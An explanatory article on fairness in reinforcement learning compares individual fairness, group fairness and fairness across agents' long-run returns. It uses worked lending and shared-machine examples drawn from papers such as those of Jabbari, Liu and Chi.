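# Fairness across agents' long-run returns in reinforcement learning, compared with individual and group fairness

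## Decisions over time that affect several parties

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. Each decision brings a numerical reward, and the system adjusts its behaviour to make its total reward over the long run as large as it can. Researchers have applied it to games and robots, and also to decisions that affect several parties at once. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, describe systems that choose whom to interview for a job, allocate vaccines across a social network and divide wireless capacity among users. A single total doesn't show which parties gained or lost. Researchers working on fairness in reinforcement learning therefore study how such a system should treat the parties it affects, and how to compute behaviour that does so.

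Most earlier work on fairness in machine learning concerned one-off decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. A rule that looks fair for one decision can do harm when decisions repeat. Suppose a bank approves more applicants from a disadvantaged group to equalise approval rates. Some of the new borrowers default, their credit scores fall, and their next applications are less likely to succeed than before. Earlier findings of this sort led Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019) to model the feedback explicitly in *Fairness with Dynamics*.

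### States, actions and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the decision-maker (a bank, a scheduler, a central controller) observes the current state, a description of the situation, and picks an action. The action yields a reward and leads to a next state, with transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this is best understood as a restriction on the state, which must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If a borrower's third default matters more than the first, the state has to include the number of defaults.

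A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) distinguishes Markov policies, which use only the current state, from general policies, which may use the whole history of states, actions and rewards. With a single reward, some Markov policy is always among the best, so the decision-maker can ignore the history. Fairness can make the history relevant, because what each party has already received may affect who should benefit next.

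The return is the total reward from one run of the process. When a process has no natural end, the total may be infinite, so modellers usually discount, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 4 counts as 4 now, 3.6 one step later and 3.24 two steps later. The value function gives the expected return from a given state under a given policy, averaged over the randomness in the transitions and in the policy's choices. Much of the argument about fairness depends on the difference between the return from a single run and this average.

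Sutton and Barto call the decision-maker "the agent". Writers on fairness often use "agent" instead for a party whose reward counts for fairness, and the word has that meaning below.

### The bank's reward and the applicants' rewards

The textbook model has a single reward, which belongs to the decision-maker, but the lending model of Wen and colleagues gives separate rewards to the bank and the applicant. Its state consists of two numbers, α and β, which summarize the evidence for and against the applicant repaying. The bank estimates the chance of repayment as α/(α + β). If the bank offers a loan, repayment adds 1 to α and default adds 1 to β. A denial can also lower the estimate by adding an amount τ to β, on the reasoning that a rejected applicant may turn to more expensive loans and end up poorer. The bank's reward is its expected profit minus a penalty for risk, and the applicant's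 reward is 1 for an offer and 0 for a denial.

A simple example shows how one decision can change the next. A loan of 1 earns interest of 0.5 if the borrower repays, there is no penalty for risk, and τ is 1. An applicant with α = 3 and β = 1 has an estimated repayment chance of 0.75, so the bank expects a profit of 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.125. After a single denial, β rises to 2 and the estimate drops to 0.6, which lowers the expected profit to 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1. A bank that looks only at immediate profit would have accepted this person at the first application but will refuse at the second, so the first denial, whatever its reason, leads to another.

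This model does not tie the bank's reward to the applicants' rewards. The bank can do well while most applicants get nothing, and it can lose money on offers that every applicant welcomes. Other models have no separate reward for the decision-maker and start from a list of rewards, one per agent. Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use n reward functions for n agents, which yield n value functions under the same policy. The value vector lists those values at the starting state. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also use one reward per agent and note that the single reward used in training is commonly the sum of these rewards.

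An agent in this sense can also be a group or an objective. In their survey of definitions, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Reuel and Ma (2024) report that one research group wrote of "users" because a user can stand for an individual or a whole group. In another study they cover, the entries in the list are objectives of a single system, so "fairness" means balance between goals. The mathematics is the same, though the moral interest presumably differs.

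Agents also differ in whether they act or, like the loan applicants above, only receive outcomes. In a wireless network, each device can raise its own transmission power to get more data through, but this interferes with its neighbours. Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, give this example but have a central controller make all the decisions. They note that their model extends to agents who act if an "action" stands for the joint choice of all the agents. This works as long as one controller can set everyone's choice. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an alternative called independent learning, in which each agent runs its own learning algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment, so no single party chooses the policy.

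### Two agents and one machine

Ju and colleagues motivate their work with two jobs that compete for one machine. A small numerical version of this example can be used to compare definitions of fairness. Agents A and B share a machine for ten steps, and at each step the decision-maker gives it to one of them. Agent A earns 4 for each step with the machine, agent B earns 1, and whoever waits earns 0. Rewards are not discounted. The choice at one step does not affect what is possible at the next, so the problem needs only one state, "machine free".

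Let x be the expected number of steps that go to A. Then A's value is 4x, B's value is 10 − x, and the sum is 10 + 3x. The sum is largest at x = 10, so a decision-maker who maximises it gives A every step, and the returns are 40 for A and 0 for B.

| Steps for A | Steps for B | Returns (A, B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | (40, 0) | 40 |
| 8 | 2 | (32, 2) | 34 |
| 5 | 5 | (20, 5) | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | (8, 8) | 16 |
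| 0 | 10 | (0, 10) | 10 |

Maximising the total return leaves B with nothing, whether there are ten steps or a thousand. Each step moved from A to B lowers the total by 3 units, and the total doesn't depend on how the units are divided. Maximising it is an ordinary single-reward problem, since one can add up the agents' rewards at every step and treat the result as the reward.

### Occupancy measures

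The number x comes from a more general quantity. For a given policy, the occupancy measure qₕ(s, a) is the probability that at step h the process is in state s and the decision-maker takes action a. Its use lies in the fact that every agent's value is linear in it. At step h, agent i expects to earn the reward for each state-action pair times the probability of that pair, and the expectation of a total is the total of the expectations. So

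Vᵢ = Σ rᵢ(s, a) · qₕ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions. At the machine, the occupancy measure for "machine free, give it to A" is the chance that A gets step h. Adding this up over ten steps gives x, and multiplying by 4 gives A's value. With discounting the formula survives, provided each step's probabilities carry that step's discount as a weight, which is how Wen and colleagues write it.

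A table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it meets three linear conditions. The entries must be non-negative. At the first step, the entries for each state must add up to the probability of starting there. At every later step, the entries for each state must add up to the probability of arriving there from the step before. Under the corresponding policy, the probability of action a in state s at step h is qₕ(s, a) divided by the sum of the entries for s at that step.

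The policy's action probabilities do not have this property. Suppose instead that B earns 1 only if the decision-maker sets the machine up at step one and runs it at step two. A policy that always does both gives B a value of 1, and a policy that never does either gives B 0. If the decision-maker averages the two policies' action probabilities, each task happens with probability ½ and B's value is ¼. Averaging their occupancy measures produces a policy that sets the machine up half the time and always runs it when it is ready, so B's value is ½.

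Mixing occupancy measures therefore mixes their value vectors in the same proportions, so any point between two achievable value vectors is also achievable. In the shared machine example, these points form the straight line from (40, 0) to (0, 10). This is why the algorithm of Ju and colleagues searches over occupancy measures.

### Where notions of fairness differ

Researchers who define fairness differently would not all call (40, 0) unfair. When they disagree, it is usually over one of five questions.

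Definitions of fairness may differ in whose treatment they compare: single people, groups, the options open to the decision-maker, or the agents of a model. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) extends the Markov decision process to list individuals and groups explicitly. Groups can overlap and people can move between them, as when a bank customer travels and makes a purchase from another continent. In the paper's experiments on hiring and fraud detection, fairness between groups did not necessarily bring fairness between individuals, or vice versa. For example, if two members of one group earn 10 and 0 and two members of another earn 5 each, the groups' average returns are equal but the individuals' returns are not.

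A fairness criterion must also specify which quantity to compare. Giving A and B equal turns at the machine yields returns of (20, 5), while equalizing their returns requires two steps for A and eight for B. In lending, Wen and colleagues count offers, while the simulation in *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) compares the number of loans that go to each of two groups. A borrower who defaults in that simulation loses credit score, so a loan can leave its recipient worse off. In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), each group's long-term well-being must be defined separately from the bank's profit. Another option is to compare approval rates only among people who merit approval. That requires knowing who they are, and as Cimpean and colleagues observe, an employer learns how well someone does the job only after hiring them.

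Fairness can be a constraint on the policy or its goal. Wen and colleagues maximise the bank's profit among policies under which two groups do equally well on average, or nearly so. Mandal and Gan score each policy by a fairness measure on the agents' values and look for the policy with the highest score. At the machine, a decision-maker who maximises the sum of the returns but must leave B at least 2 ends up at (32, 2), while one who maximises the lower of the two returns ends up at (8, 8).

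The returns being compared also depend on the period measured. Suppose A has the machine for the first five steps and B for the last five. The returns are (20, 0) after five steps and (20, 5) after all ten. Cimpean and colleagues define their measures over a history with a stated start and end, which at least makes the choice of period visible. Discounting makes the order of turns matter too. At γ = 0.9, the discounted returns are about 16.4 for A and 2.4 for B if A goes first, and about 9.7 for A and 4.1 for B if B goes first.

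Finally, suppose the decision-maker tosses a fair coin once and gives the winner all ten steps. Every run ends at (40, 0) or (0, 10), yet the value vector is (20, 5), the same as if A and B had taken turns. Judged by value vectors alone, the coin toss and turn-taking are equally fair. Siddique and colleagues average each agent's return over chance and only then apply a welfare function, a formula that turns a list of returns into one score. They argue that the reverse order cannot guarantee fair treatment. Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, had used the reverse order, scoring each run and then averaging the scores.

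In 2023, Ju and colleagues contrasted their own approach, fairness across the agents' value functions, with individual fairness, group fairness and fairness as a constraint. These categories are a useful guide to the literature, but one piece of work can fit several of them because they classify work by different features. "Individual" and "group" describe whose treatment is compared, "constraint" describes the role of fairness in the optimisation, and "value function" describes the quantity compared. For example, Ju and colleagues classify the work of Wen and colleagues as group fairness, and it does compare groups. But it also imposes fairness as a constraint, and it equalises each group's expected cumulative reward, which is effectively a value function if a group can count as an agent.

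## Individual fairness: not favouring the worse option

The term "individual fairness" refers to two different rules. The older one is that similar people should get similar treatment. The other is that a decision-maker should never favour a worse option over a better one, and research on fairness in reinforcement learning began with this rule. Applying the two rules requires different information, and a decision can satisfy one and violate the other.

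### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, studied classifiers that sort people into outcomes such as "loan" and "no loan". Their classifiers may use chance, so each person x faces a probability distribution over outcomes, M(x). They also assume a metric d(x, y), which measures how much two people differ for the task at hand. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

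D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two distributions. With only two outcomes, D can simply be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the bank approves one with probability 0.9, it must approve the other with probability at least 0.8.

A bank could meet this condition by giving everyone the same 30% chance of a loan. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the decision-maker choose the classifier that minimises its own losses from those that meet the condition. The metric doesn't determine who benefits. Two advertisers may use the same metric of creditworthiness, one to target people with good credit and the other to target people with poor credit.

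The protection depends on how good the metric is. Dwork and colleagues don't trust the decision-maker to supply it, and suggest that a regulator impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, in public. They admit that justifying access to such a metric is among the hardest parts of their approach. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) assumes only a regulator who can recognise an unfair pair of decisions but cannot state a metric or say how bad the violation was. Even so, the number of violations its algorithm commits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

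*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) imposed the similarity condition on a learner at every round. In its model, people arrive one at a time, and the learner sees each person's features and chooses between two treatments. The best policy would otherwise switch abruptly from one treatment to the other where their expected rewards cross, but the condition makes the switch gradual. Suppose a lender expects to profit from applicants who score above 0.5, and the chance of a loan may change by at most 5 times the difference in score. The chance must then rise from 0 to 1 over a range of at least 0.2, say from a score of 0.4 to 0.6. An applicant at 0.45 gets a loan a quarter of the time, although the lender expects to lose money on it.

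The learner also needs data to find the best shape for this gradual switch. Xue and colleagues measure regret, the total reward lost compared with the best fair policy. With four features, regret grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, whereas an unconstrained learner's regret, measured against the best unconstrained policy, grows as √T. Over a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate for the main distance measure they analyse.

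In Xue and colleagues' model, a decision doesn't influence who arrives next. Cimpean and colleagues apply the similarity idea to a Markov decision process, where a decision can have that influence. They compare the action probabilities that different people faced over a window of recent decisions, because comparing each newcomer with everyone seen before soon takes too much computation. They leave sensitive features such as gender out of the similarity metric, so that a difference in gender cannot justify different treatment.

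### Merit in bandit problems

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) introduced the rule against favouring a worse option. It studies bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. In each round, a learner picks one of k options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. An arm can stand for a population from which one person applies in each round. The learner is fair if it picks one arm with higher probability than another only when that arm's true expected reward is higher. With high probability, this must hold in every round, including the early ones, when the learner has almost no data.

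Joseph and colleagues need no outside metric, because expected reward measures merit. They point out that a weaker version of their rule, equal chances for equal expected rewards, is a special case of Dwork's condition. But the full rules can conflict. Suppose a bank can make one loan, and two applicants have repayment chances of 0.70 and 0.69. The merit rule lets the bank always choose the stronger applicant. The similarity rule forbids this if its metric places the two only 0.01 apart, since their chances of a loan would be 1 and 0. It does allow chances of 0.496 for the stronger applicant and 0.504 for the weaker, which the merit rule forbids because they favour the weaker applicant.

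A decision-maker that already knows all the expected rewards loses nothing by obeying the merit rule, since the best policy never favours a worse arm. The rule reduces reward during learning, because the learner must pick two arms equally often until the data show which is better. Any earlier preference might favour the worse one.

This restriction applies along chains of arms whose confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the learner's confidence intervals for expected reward are 0.2 to 0.4 for X, 0.35 to 0.55 for Y and 0.5 to 0.7 for Z. The intervals for X and Y overlap, so the learner must choose those two arms with equal probability, and the same applies to Y and Z. It must therefore choose each of the three arms with probability one third, even though the intervals already indicate that Z is better than X.

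Joseph and colleagues proved that with k arms, a fair learner can need on the order of k³ rounds before its average performance approaches the best arm's, while an ordinary learner needs on the order of k. With ten arms, that is on the order of 1,000 rounds compared with 10. In the cases they construct, neighbouring arms may be equal or may differ by as little as 1/(3k). Detecting a gap that small takes about k² observations of an arm, and the learner has to spread its choices over all k arms until it detects one, so it needs about k³ rounds in total.

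How much fairness slows learning depends heavily on the problem. Joseph and colleagues also study bandits in which the learner sees each applicant's features. If expected reward is a linear function of the features, fairness slows learning only moderately. But if an applicant repays exactly when several unknown conditions all hold, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no previous default, a fair learner can need a number of rounds exponential in the number of features.

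Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, found that for linear rewards, the lowest achievable regret rises from the order of log T to the order of log² T when the merit rule must hold for every possible context at once, including rare ones. They also found that regret is a poor indicator of unfairness. Someone who tampers slightly with the reward data can make a learner favour one of two equally good sellers for the rest of the run. The learner's total reward hardly changes, because the sellers are equally good, but the other seller loses most of the exposure.

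The merit rule limits favouritism towards worse arms but never requires the learner to choose them. Liu and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* with two arms whose average rewards are 1.0 and 0.8. Always choosing the better arm satisfies the merit rule. But the weaker arm gives the higher reward 40% of the time, so under their own rule, calibrated fairness, the learner should choose it 40% of the time. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021) instead makes each arm's share of selections proportional to a chosen measure of its merit. If that measure is the average reward, the shares here are about 56% and 44%. The word "meritocratic" is now also used for selection in proportion to merit, as in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026).

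### Merit measured over the long run

In a bandit problem, an action affects only the current reward. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017) extended the merit rule to Markov decision processes in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, which shares its main title with the later survey by Reuel and Ma. They measure an action's merit by Q*(s, a), the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Let L(s, a, h) be the probability that the learner picks a in state s after a history h. The learner is fair if, for every pair of actions a and a′,

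Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′) implies L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h).

This must hold in every state and every round, with high probability, whatever Markov decision process the learner faces. If two actions are equally good, the condition applies in both directions, so they must have equal probabilities.

Immediate reward would be a poor measure of merit here. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and another gives nothing now and 2 at the next step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, their long-run values are 1 and 1.8. A rule based on immediate reward would forbid the decision-maker to favour the more valuable action. Jabbari and colleagues give the example of a firm that recruits from unfamiliar parts of the applicant pool, which somewhat lowers short-term productivity but later gives the firm a stronger pool to choose from.

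They also define two looser versions, each with a tolerance, written η here:

- Approximate-choice fairness lets the learner favour a worse action slightly. If Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a′), then L(s, a, h) must be at least L(s, a′, h) − η.
- Approximate-action fairness lets the learner favour a slightly worse action. Only if Q*(s, a) > Q*(s, a′) + η must L(s, a, h) be at least L(s, a′, h).

If two actions are worth 5.0 and 4.9 and the tolerance is 0.2, a learner under approximate-choice fairness may pick the worse action up to 60% of the time. Under approximate-action fairness, it may pick the worse action every time, because the 0.1 difference in value is smaller than the tolerance.

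### A chain that a fair learner can hardly climb

Exact fairness can make learning extremely slow, as Jabbari and colleagues prove with a simple example. It has n states in a row. In each state, the learner can go right, to the next state, or left, back to the start. Going right in the last state means staying there. Every state before the last gives a reward of ½ per step. The last gives either ½ or 1, and the learner has to reach it to find out which.

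If the last state gives a reward of ½, every action in every state has the same long-run value, and a fair learner must choose left and right with equal probability. If the last state gives a reward of 1, going right is better everywhere. Until it reaches the last state, the learner can't tell the two cases apart, so it must choose left and right with equal probability at every step to be fair in both.

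To reach the end, the fair learner needs n − 1 "right" tosses in a row, and a single "left" sends it back to the start. This takes 2ⁿ − 2 steps on average, which is about 1,000 for ten states and about a million for twenty. With twenty states, an ordinary learner would walk right and arrive in 19 steps without losing anything, since all the earlier states give the same reward. With k actions, only one of which leads onwards, a fair learner needs on the order of kⁿ steps to come close to optimal performance.

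A bandit learner that chooses evenly among its k arms still tries each arm about once every k rounds, so it keeps learning about all of them. In the chain, the learner must make a long run of particular choices before it can learn what it needs to know, and choosing evenly almost never produces such a run.

Approximate-choice fairness helps little, because the expected time to climb still grows exponentially with the number of states. With a tolerance of 0.1, the learner may go right 55% of the time, which reduces the expected time to climb twenty states from about a million steps to about 190,000.

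### What Fair-E³ achieves

Approximate-action fairness restricts the learner much less. For this version, Jabbari and colleagues built Fair-E³, an adaptation of E³, an earlier algorithm that balances exploring with earning reward. Fair-E³ classes states as known or unknown. In an unknown state, it chooses actions uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps and records what happens. A state becomes known after enough of these random walks for the algorithm to estimate its reward, its transitions and the long-run value of each action.

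In a known state, the algorithm discards every action whose estimated value is too far below the best. It then uses the remaining actions to plan a quick route to an unknown state. If that plan is likely enough to succeed, the algorithm follows it; otherwise, it follows the plan that earns the most reward within the known states. Random walks favour no action, and both plans use only actions close to the best, so the algorithm stays approximately fair while it learns.

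The number of steps Fair-E³ needs to perform nearly optimally is polynomial in the number of states, so it avoids the exponential number of steps seen in the chain. But the bound also contains the factor k^(1/(1−γ)), and Jabbari and colleagues state that any approximate-action fair learner needs a number of steps at least exponential in 1/(1−γ). With two actions, the factor is about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and about 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99. The factor arises because the algorithm estimates long-run values from random walks, and the chance that a random walk follows one particular sequence of actions shrinks exponentially with the sequence's length.

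Jabbari and colleagues reply that researchers usually treat γ as a constant, and that 1/(1−γ) is normally far smaller than the number of states. Their reply is reasonable for decisions whose effects fade within a few steps, but less reassuring for lending or hiring, where an early decision can matter for years and γ should be close to 1.

### The case for so strict a rule

Ordinary learning algorithms often try whichever action might turn out best, so they favour options before they have evidence that those options are better. Jabbari and colleagues reject this because decisions made during learning affect people. An applicant turned away while a firm's algorithm is still learning gains nothing from its later accuracy, and some systems never stop learning. They also see no way to exempt even a small fraction of decisions from the fairness requirement, since those decisions might all affect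 the same small group of people.

I don't think the argument supports tossing a coin in every case.

In the chain, "left" and "right" need not represent people, so choosing evenly between them may protect nobody. Jabbari and colleagues ask the reader to think of actions as choices that affect individuals, such as which applicants to hire, and their defence depends on that interpretation. Even in hiring, a lottery with equal odds disadvantages strong applicants, who get no better chance than weak ones until the learner can rank them.

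Jabbari and colleagues also present their rule as necessary for fairness but not sufficient. This strengthens their negative result, since even a minimal demand can make learning exponentially slow. It also makes Fair-E³ less impressive, since an algorithm can meet the rule and still be unfair.

They admit that the rule permits what they call conditional discrimination. A firm can hire from group A whenever A's candidate is better, and toss a coin when B's is better. If each group has the better candidate half the time, A gets 75% of the jobs and B gets 25%, although the groups are equally good.

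### Whose long-run value

Q* predicts long-run return, but only the decision-maker's. In the shared-machine example, suppose the decision-maker's reward is the sum of the two agents' rewards. With m steps left, giving the machine to A and then acting optimally yields 4m, while giving it to B for one step before acting optimally yields 4m − 3. A is therefore the better option at every step, and a policy is fair in Jabbari and colleagues' sense exactly when A's chance of getting the machine is never lower than B's.

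Always serving A satisfies the rule and gives A a return of 40 and B a return of 0. A fair coin toss at every step also satisfies it, with expected returns of 20 for A and 5 for B. Strict turn-taking gives the same expected returns but fails, because on B's turns the decision-maker chooses the worse option for certain. The policy that gives each agent 8 also fails, since it must serve B more often than A. The rule doesn't guarantee B any return, and it caps B's expected return at 5. By contrast, choosing in proportion to reward would give A an expected eight steps and B two, for expected returns of 32 and 2.

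If the decision-maker instead cared only about B's output, always serving B would satisfy the merit rule. Cimpean and colleagues raise this problem for hiring: when the reward measures the firm's benefit, a rule based on it may not be fair from the applicant's point of view. In fraud detection, the merit rule could justify flagging more transactions from a continent because fraud is more common there, which would burden honest customers there.

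The rule also ignores how the current state came about. In the earlier loan example, a single denial turns a profitable applicant into an unprofitable one. The rule lets a bank that looks only at immediate profit decide the first application by a coin toss and, if the applicant loses, refuse every later application. Two identical applicants can thus have very different returns even though every decision satisfied the rule. Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether their guarantee could apply across time, and not only across the actions available at one moment, without a large loss of performance.

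*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires that the decisions made for a person would have had the same distribution if a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, had been different. This rules out a policy that favours A because of such an attribute, but it doesn't help B if B earns less at the machine for an unrelated reason.

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) separates action fairness, which compares people's chances of receiving each decision, from outcome fairness, which compares the benefit they can expect from it. A lender that gives men and women with the same record equal chances of a loan satisfies action fairness, but it fails outcome fairness if men can expect to benefit more from the loans.

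## Group fairness: equal results on average between groups

A lender can obey either rule of individual fairness and still give one racial group far fewer loans than another. Group fairness requires some average, such as the approval rate, to be equal or nearly equal between groups defined by an attribute such as race or gender. Checking this requires only each person's group and the quantity to average, not a similarity metric or a ranking of applicants.

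### Two rules for a single decision

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates across groups, so a bank that approves 70% of the applicants in one group must approve 70% in the other. Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates only among applicants who would repay. The bank can't tell in advance who they are, but it can estimate their number from credit scores. If 50 people in a group would repay and 30 of them get loans, the group's rate is 60%, regardless of how many other loans end in default.

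Both rules concern one round of decisions. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to credit scores afterwards. In their model, the bank sets a cutoff score for each group to earn as much as the rule allows. Their simulations add 75 points to a borrower's score after repayment, subtract 150 after a default, and leave it unchanged if the bank refuses the loan. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. If the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, it makes money on average only from borrowers whose chance of repayment exceeds 80%.

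Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 repay with probability 0.9, 20 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.2. Another group has 900 applicants, of whom 630 repay with probability 0.9 and 270 with probability 0.7. The bank's most profitable choices under each rule are as follows.

| Rule | Loans, small group | Loans, large group | Mean score change, small group | Bank's profit |
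|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 20 of 100 | 630 of 900 | +10.5 | 325 |
| Demographic parity | 70 of 100 | 630 of 900 | −19.5 | 225 |
| Equality of opportunity | 40 of 100 | about 611 of 900 | +12 | about 305 |

Under demographic parity, the bank loses less by raising the small group's approval rate than by lowering the large group's. It therefore lends to 30 people who will probably default, and each of them can expect to lose 105 points. This leaves the small group worse off than if the bank had only maximized profit, even though the rule is meant to help that group.

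Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's scores against the share of the group that gets loans. The curve rises while loans go to people likely to repay, then falls, eventually below zero. In the example, it peaks at 40% and crosses zero at about 51%. As long as a bank is more cautious than the borrowers' own interest requires, maximising profit never lowers a group's average score. Demographic parity can lower it if the group is small enough, and so can equality of opportunity. Neither rule is always safer than the other. Equality of opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, if the bank was already lending to a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's.

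The simulations used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. At ten times, it did not, because the bank approved so few people in either group that the shared approval rate stayed below the level that would lower that average. Equality of opportunity did not lower the average in either case. Liu and colleagues also found that both rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, since it would otherwise lend that group too little. Extra loans would look more beneficial if a refusal could lower someone's later chances, as in the lending model of Wen and colleagues.

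A decision-maker concerned with what happens to people later can aim at that directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's score gain subject to a limit on lost profit, which in the example means making 40 loans. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) instead proposes choosing the most accurate classifier whose later impact on people stays within a set limit. Both approaches require knowing how decisions change people's lives, which is much harder to learn than an approval rate.

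### Parity of long-run returns

A loan can lead to a better score, then to cheaper credit and further loans, so one round of feedback may miss most of the effect. The return covers the whole sequence. Chi, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes*, give each of two groups its own Markov decision process. The two processes share their states and actions, but may differ in where people start, how they move between states and what rewards they receive. The policies satisfy return parity if

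|V₀ − V₁| ≤ ε,

where V₀ and V₁ are the groups' expected discounted returns and ε is the tolerance.

Parity may be impossible. Suppose there are two states and no action moves an agent between them. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. If one group starts in the first state and the other group in the second, then at γ = 0.9 their returns are 10 and 0 under every policy.

Where parity is possible, it helps to know what causes the gap. Chi and colleagues prove that

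|V₀ − V₁| ≤ (D_reward + R · D_policy + D_state) / (1 − γ).

D_reward is the largest difference between the groups' rewards for the same action in the same state. D_policy measures how differently the decision-maker treats the groups in the same state, averaged over the states that one group visits. D_state is the distance between the two groups' distributions over states, with later steps discounted. R is the largest possible reward.

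The last term can produce a gap even when the decision-maker treats everyone in the same state identically. Suppose both groups earn 1 per step in good standing and 0 otherwise, but one group spends 80% of its discounted time in good standing and the other 60%. At γ = 0.9, the difference of 0.2 per step adds up to a gap of 2 in returns, which comparing decisions state by state would not reveal.

The formula is only an upper bound, because differences between the groups can cancel. For example, two groups might each always be in a different state, where they receive a reward of 1 but would receive nothing in the other group's state. Their returns are equal, but the bound at γ = 0.9 is at least 20.

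Chi and colleagues built a learning algorithm to reduce D_state. Two networks, one per group, turn a person's state into features, and a shared network chooses actions from those features. The algorithm regularly adjusts the features of the group with the higher return to make them more like the other group's. It doesn't change the other group's features in that step, to avoid harming the group that is already behind. In simulations based on film and book ratings, each user received 32 recommendations, and the user's ratings served as rewards. More frequent adjustment narrowed the gap between men and women, or between younger and older users, but also lowered the total return.

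*Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same criterion under the name demographic parity. From a given starting state, every pair of groups must have expected returns within ε of each other. The name can be confused with equal approval rates, which is a different requirement. The paper studies a learner that doesn't know the environment, and aims to make both the learning process and its result fair. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) requires group fairness at each time step, so good treatment later cannot make up for bad treatment earlier.

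These definitions show that group fairness can also apply over a long time horizon, so the horizon does not distinguish it from value-based fairness. At the shared machine, agents A and B can each count as a group of one. Maximising the total return under exact return parity then gives returns of (8, 8), the same as under max-min fairness. With a tolerance of 5, the returns are (12, 7). Return parity uses the same value vector as value-based fairness, but it limits the difference between the entries, whereas a welfare function also rises with their size.

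### Making groups behave alike

Researchers usually impose return parity as a constraint on the policy. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the learning problem so that an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm treats the groups alike.

Two states are bisimilar if they give the same reward and lead with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance. For a person in state s from group g and another in state s′ from group g′, the distance under a given policy is

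d = |difference in immediate reward| + γ · (distance between their next-state distributions),

where d itself also serves to measure how far apart the next states are. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that the difference between the two people's expected returns is never larger than d. Driving d towards zero between groups therefore drives the return gap towards zero.

Equal returns, however, do not imply a small distance. If one person receives 1 now and nothing later, and another receives nothing now and 1.11 at the next step, their returns at γ = 0.9 are equal but the distance between them is about 2. The method therefore requires similar histories, which is a stricter condition than return parity.

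Their algorithm, Bisimulator, alternates between three tasks. It learns a correction to the reward that makes rewards more similar across groups. It changes the scores the learner sees, for example by showing a larger rise after repayment for the disadvantaged group, while the real scores and repayment chances stay the same. It then trains a policy on the altered rewards and scores. Because the groups' scores may barely overlap, the algorithm compares people at corresponding ranks, such as the top quarter of each group. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues liken these changes to regulation, which alters a bank's incentives without rewriting its software.

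They tested Bisimulator on simulated lending over 10,000 applications. A standard learner, PPO, gave loans to 95% of the advantaged group's good borrowers but only 42% of the disadvantaged group's. With Bisimulator, both figures rose to 100%, the distance between the groups' score distributions fell from 3.02 to 2.24, and the bank's return fell by about 7%. When repayment also depended on a hidden trait, the bank's return rose slightly. Correcting the reward alone worked about as well as correcting both. In simulated college admissions, where applicants can pay to raise their test scores, the share of the disadvantaged group's capable students who were admitted rose from 22% to 100%, with almost no loss in return.

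The 100% figures need some caution because a bank could also reach every good borrower in both groups by approving everyone, including people likely to default. Liu and colleagues show why approving likely defaulters matters. The narrower score gap is better evidence, although a gap can also narrow because one group's scores fall.

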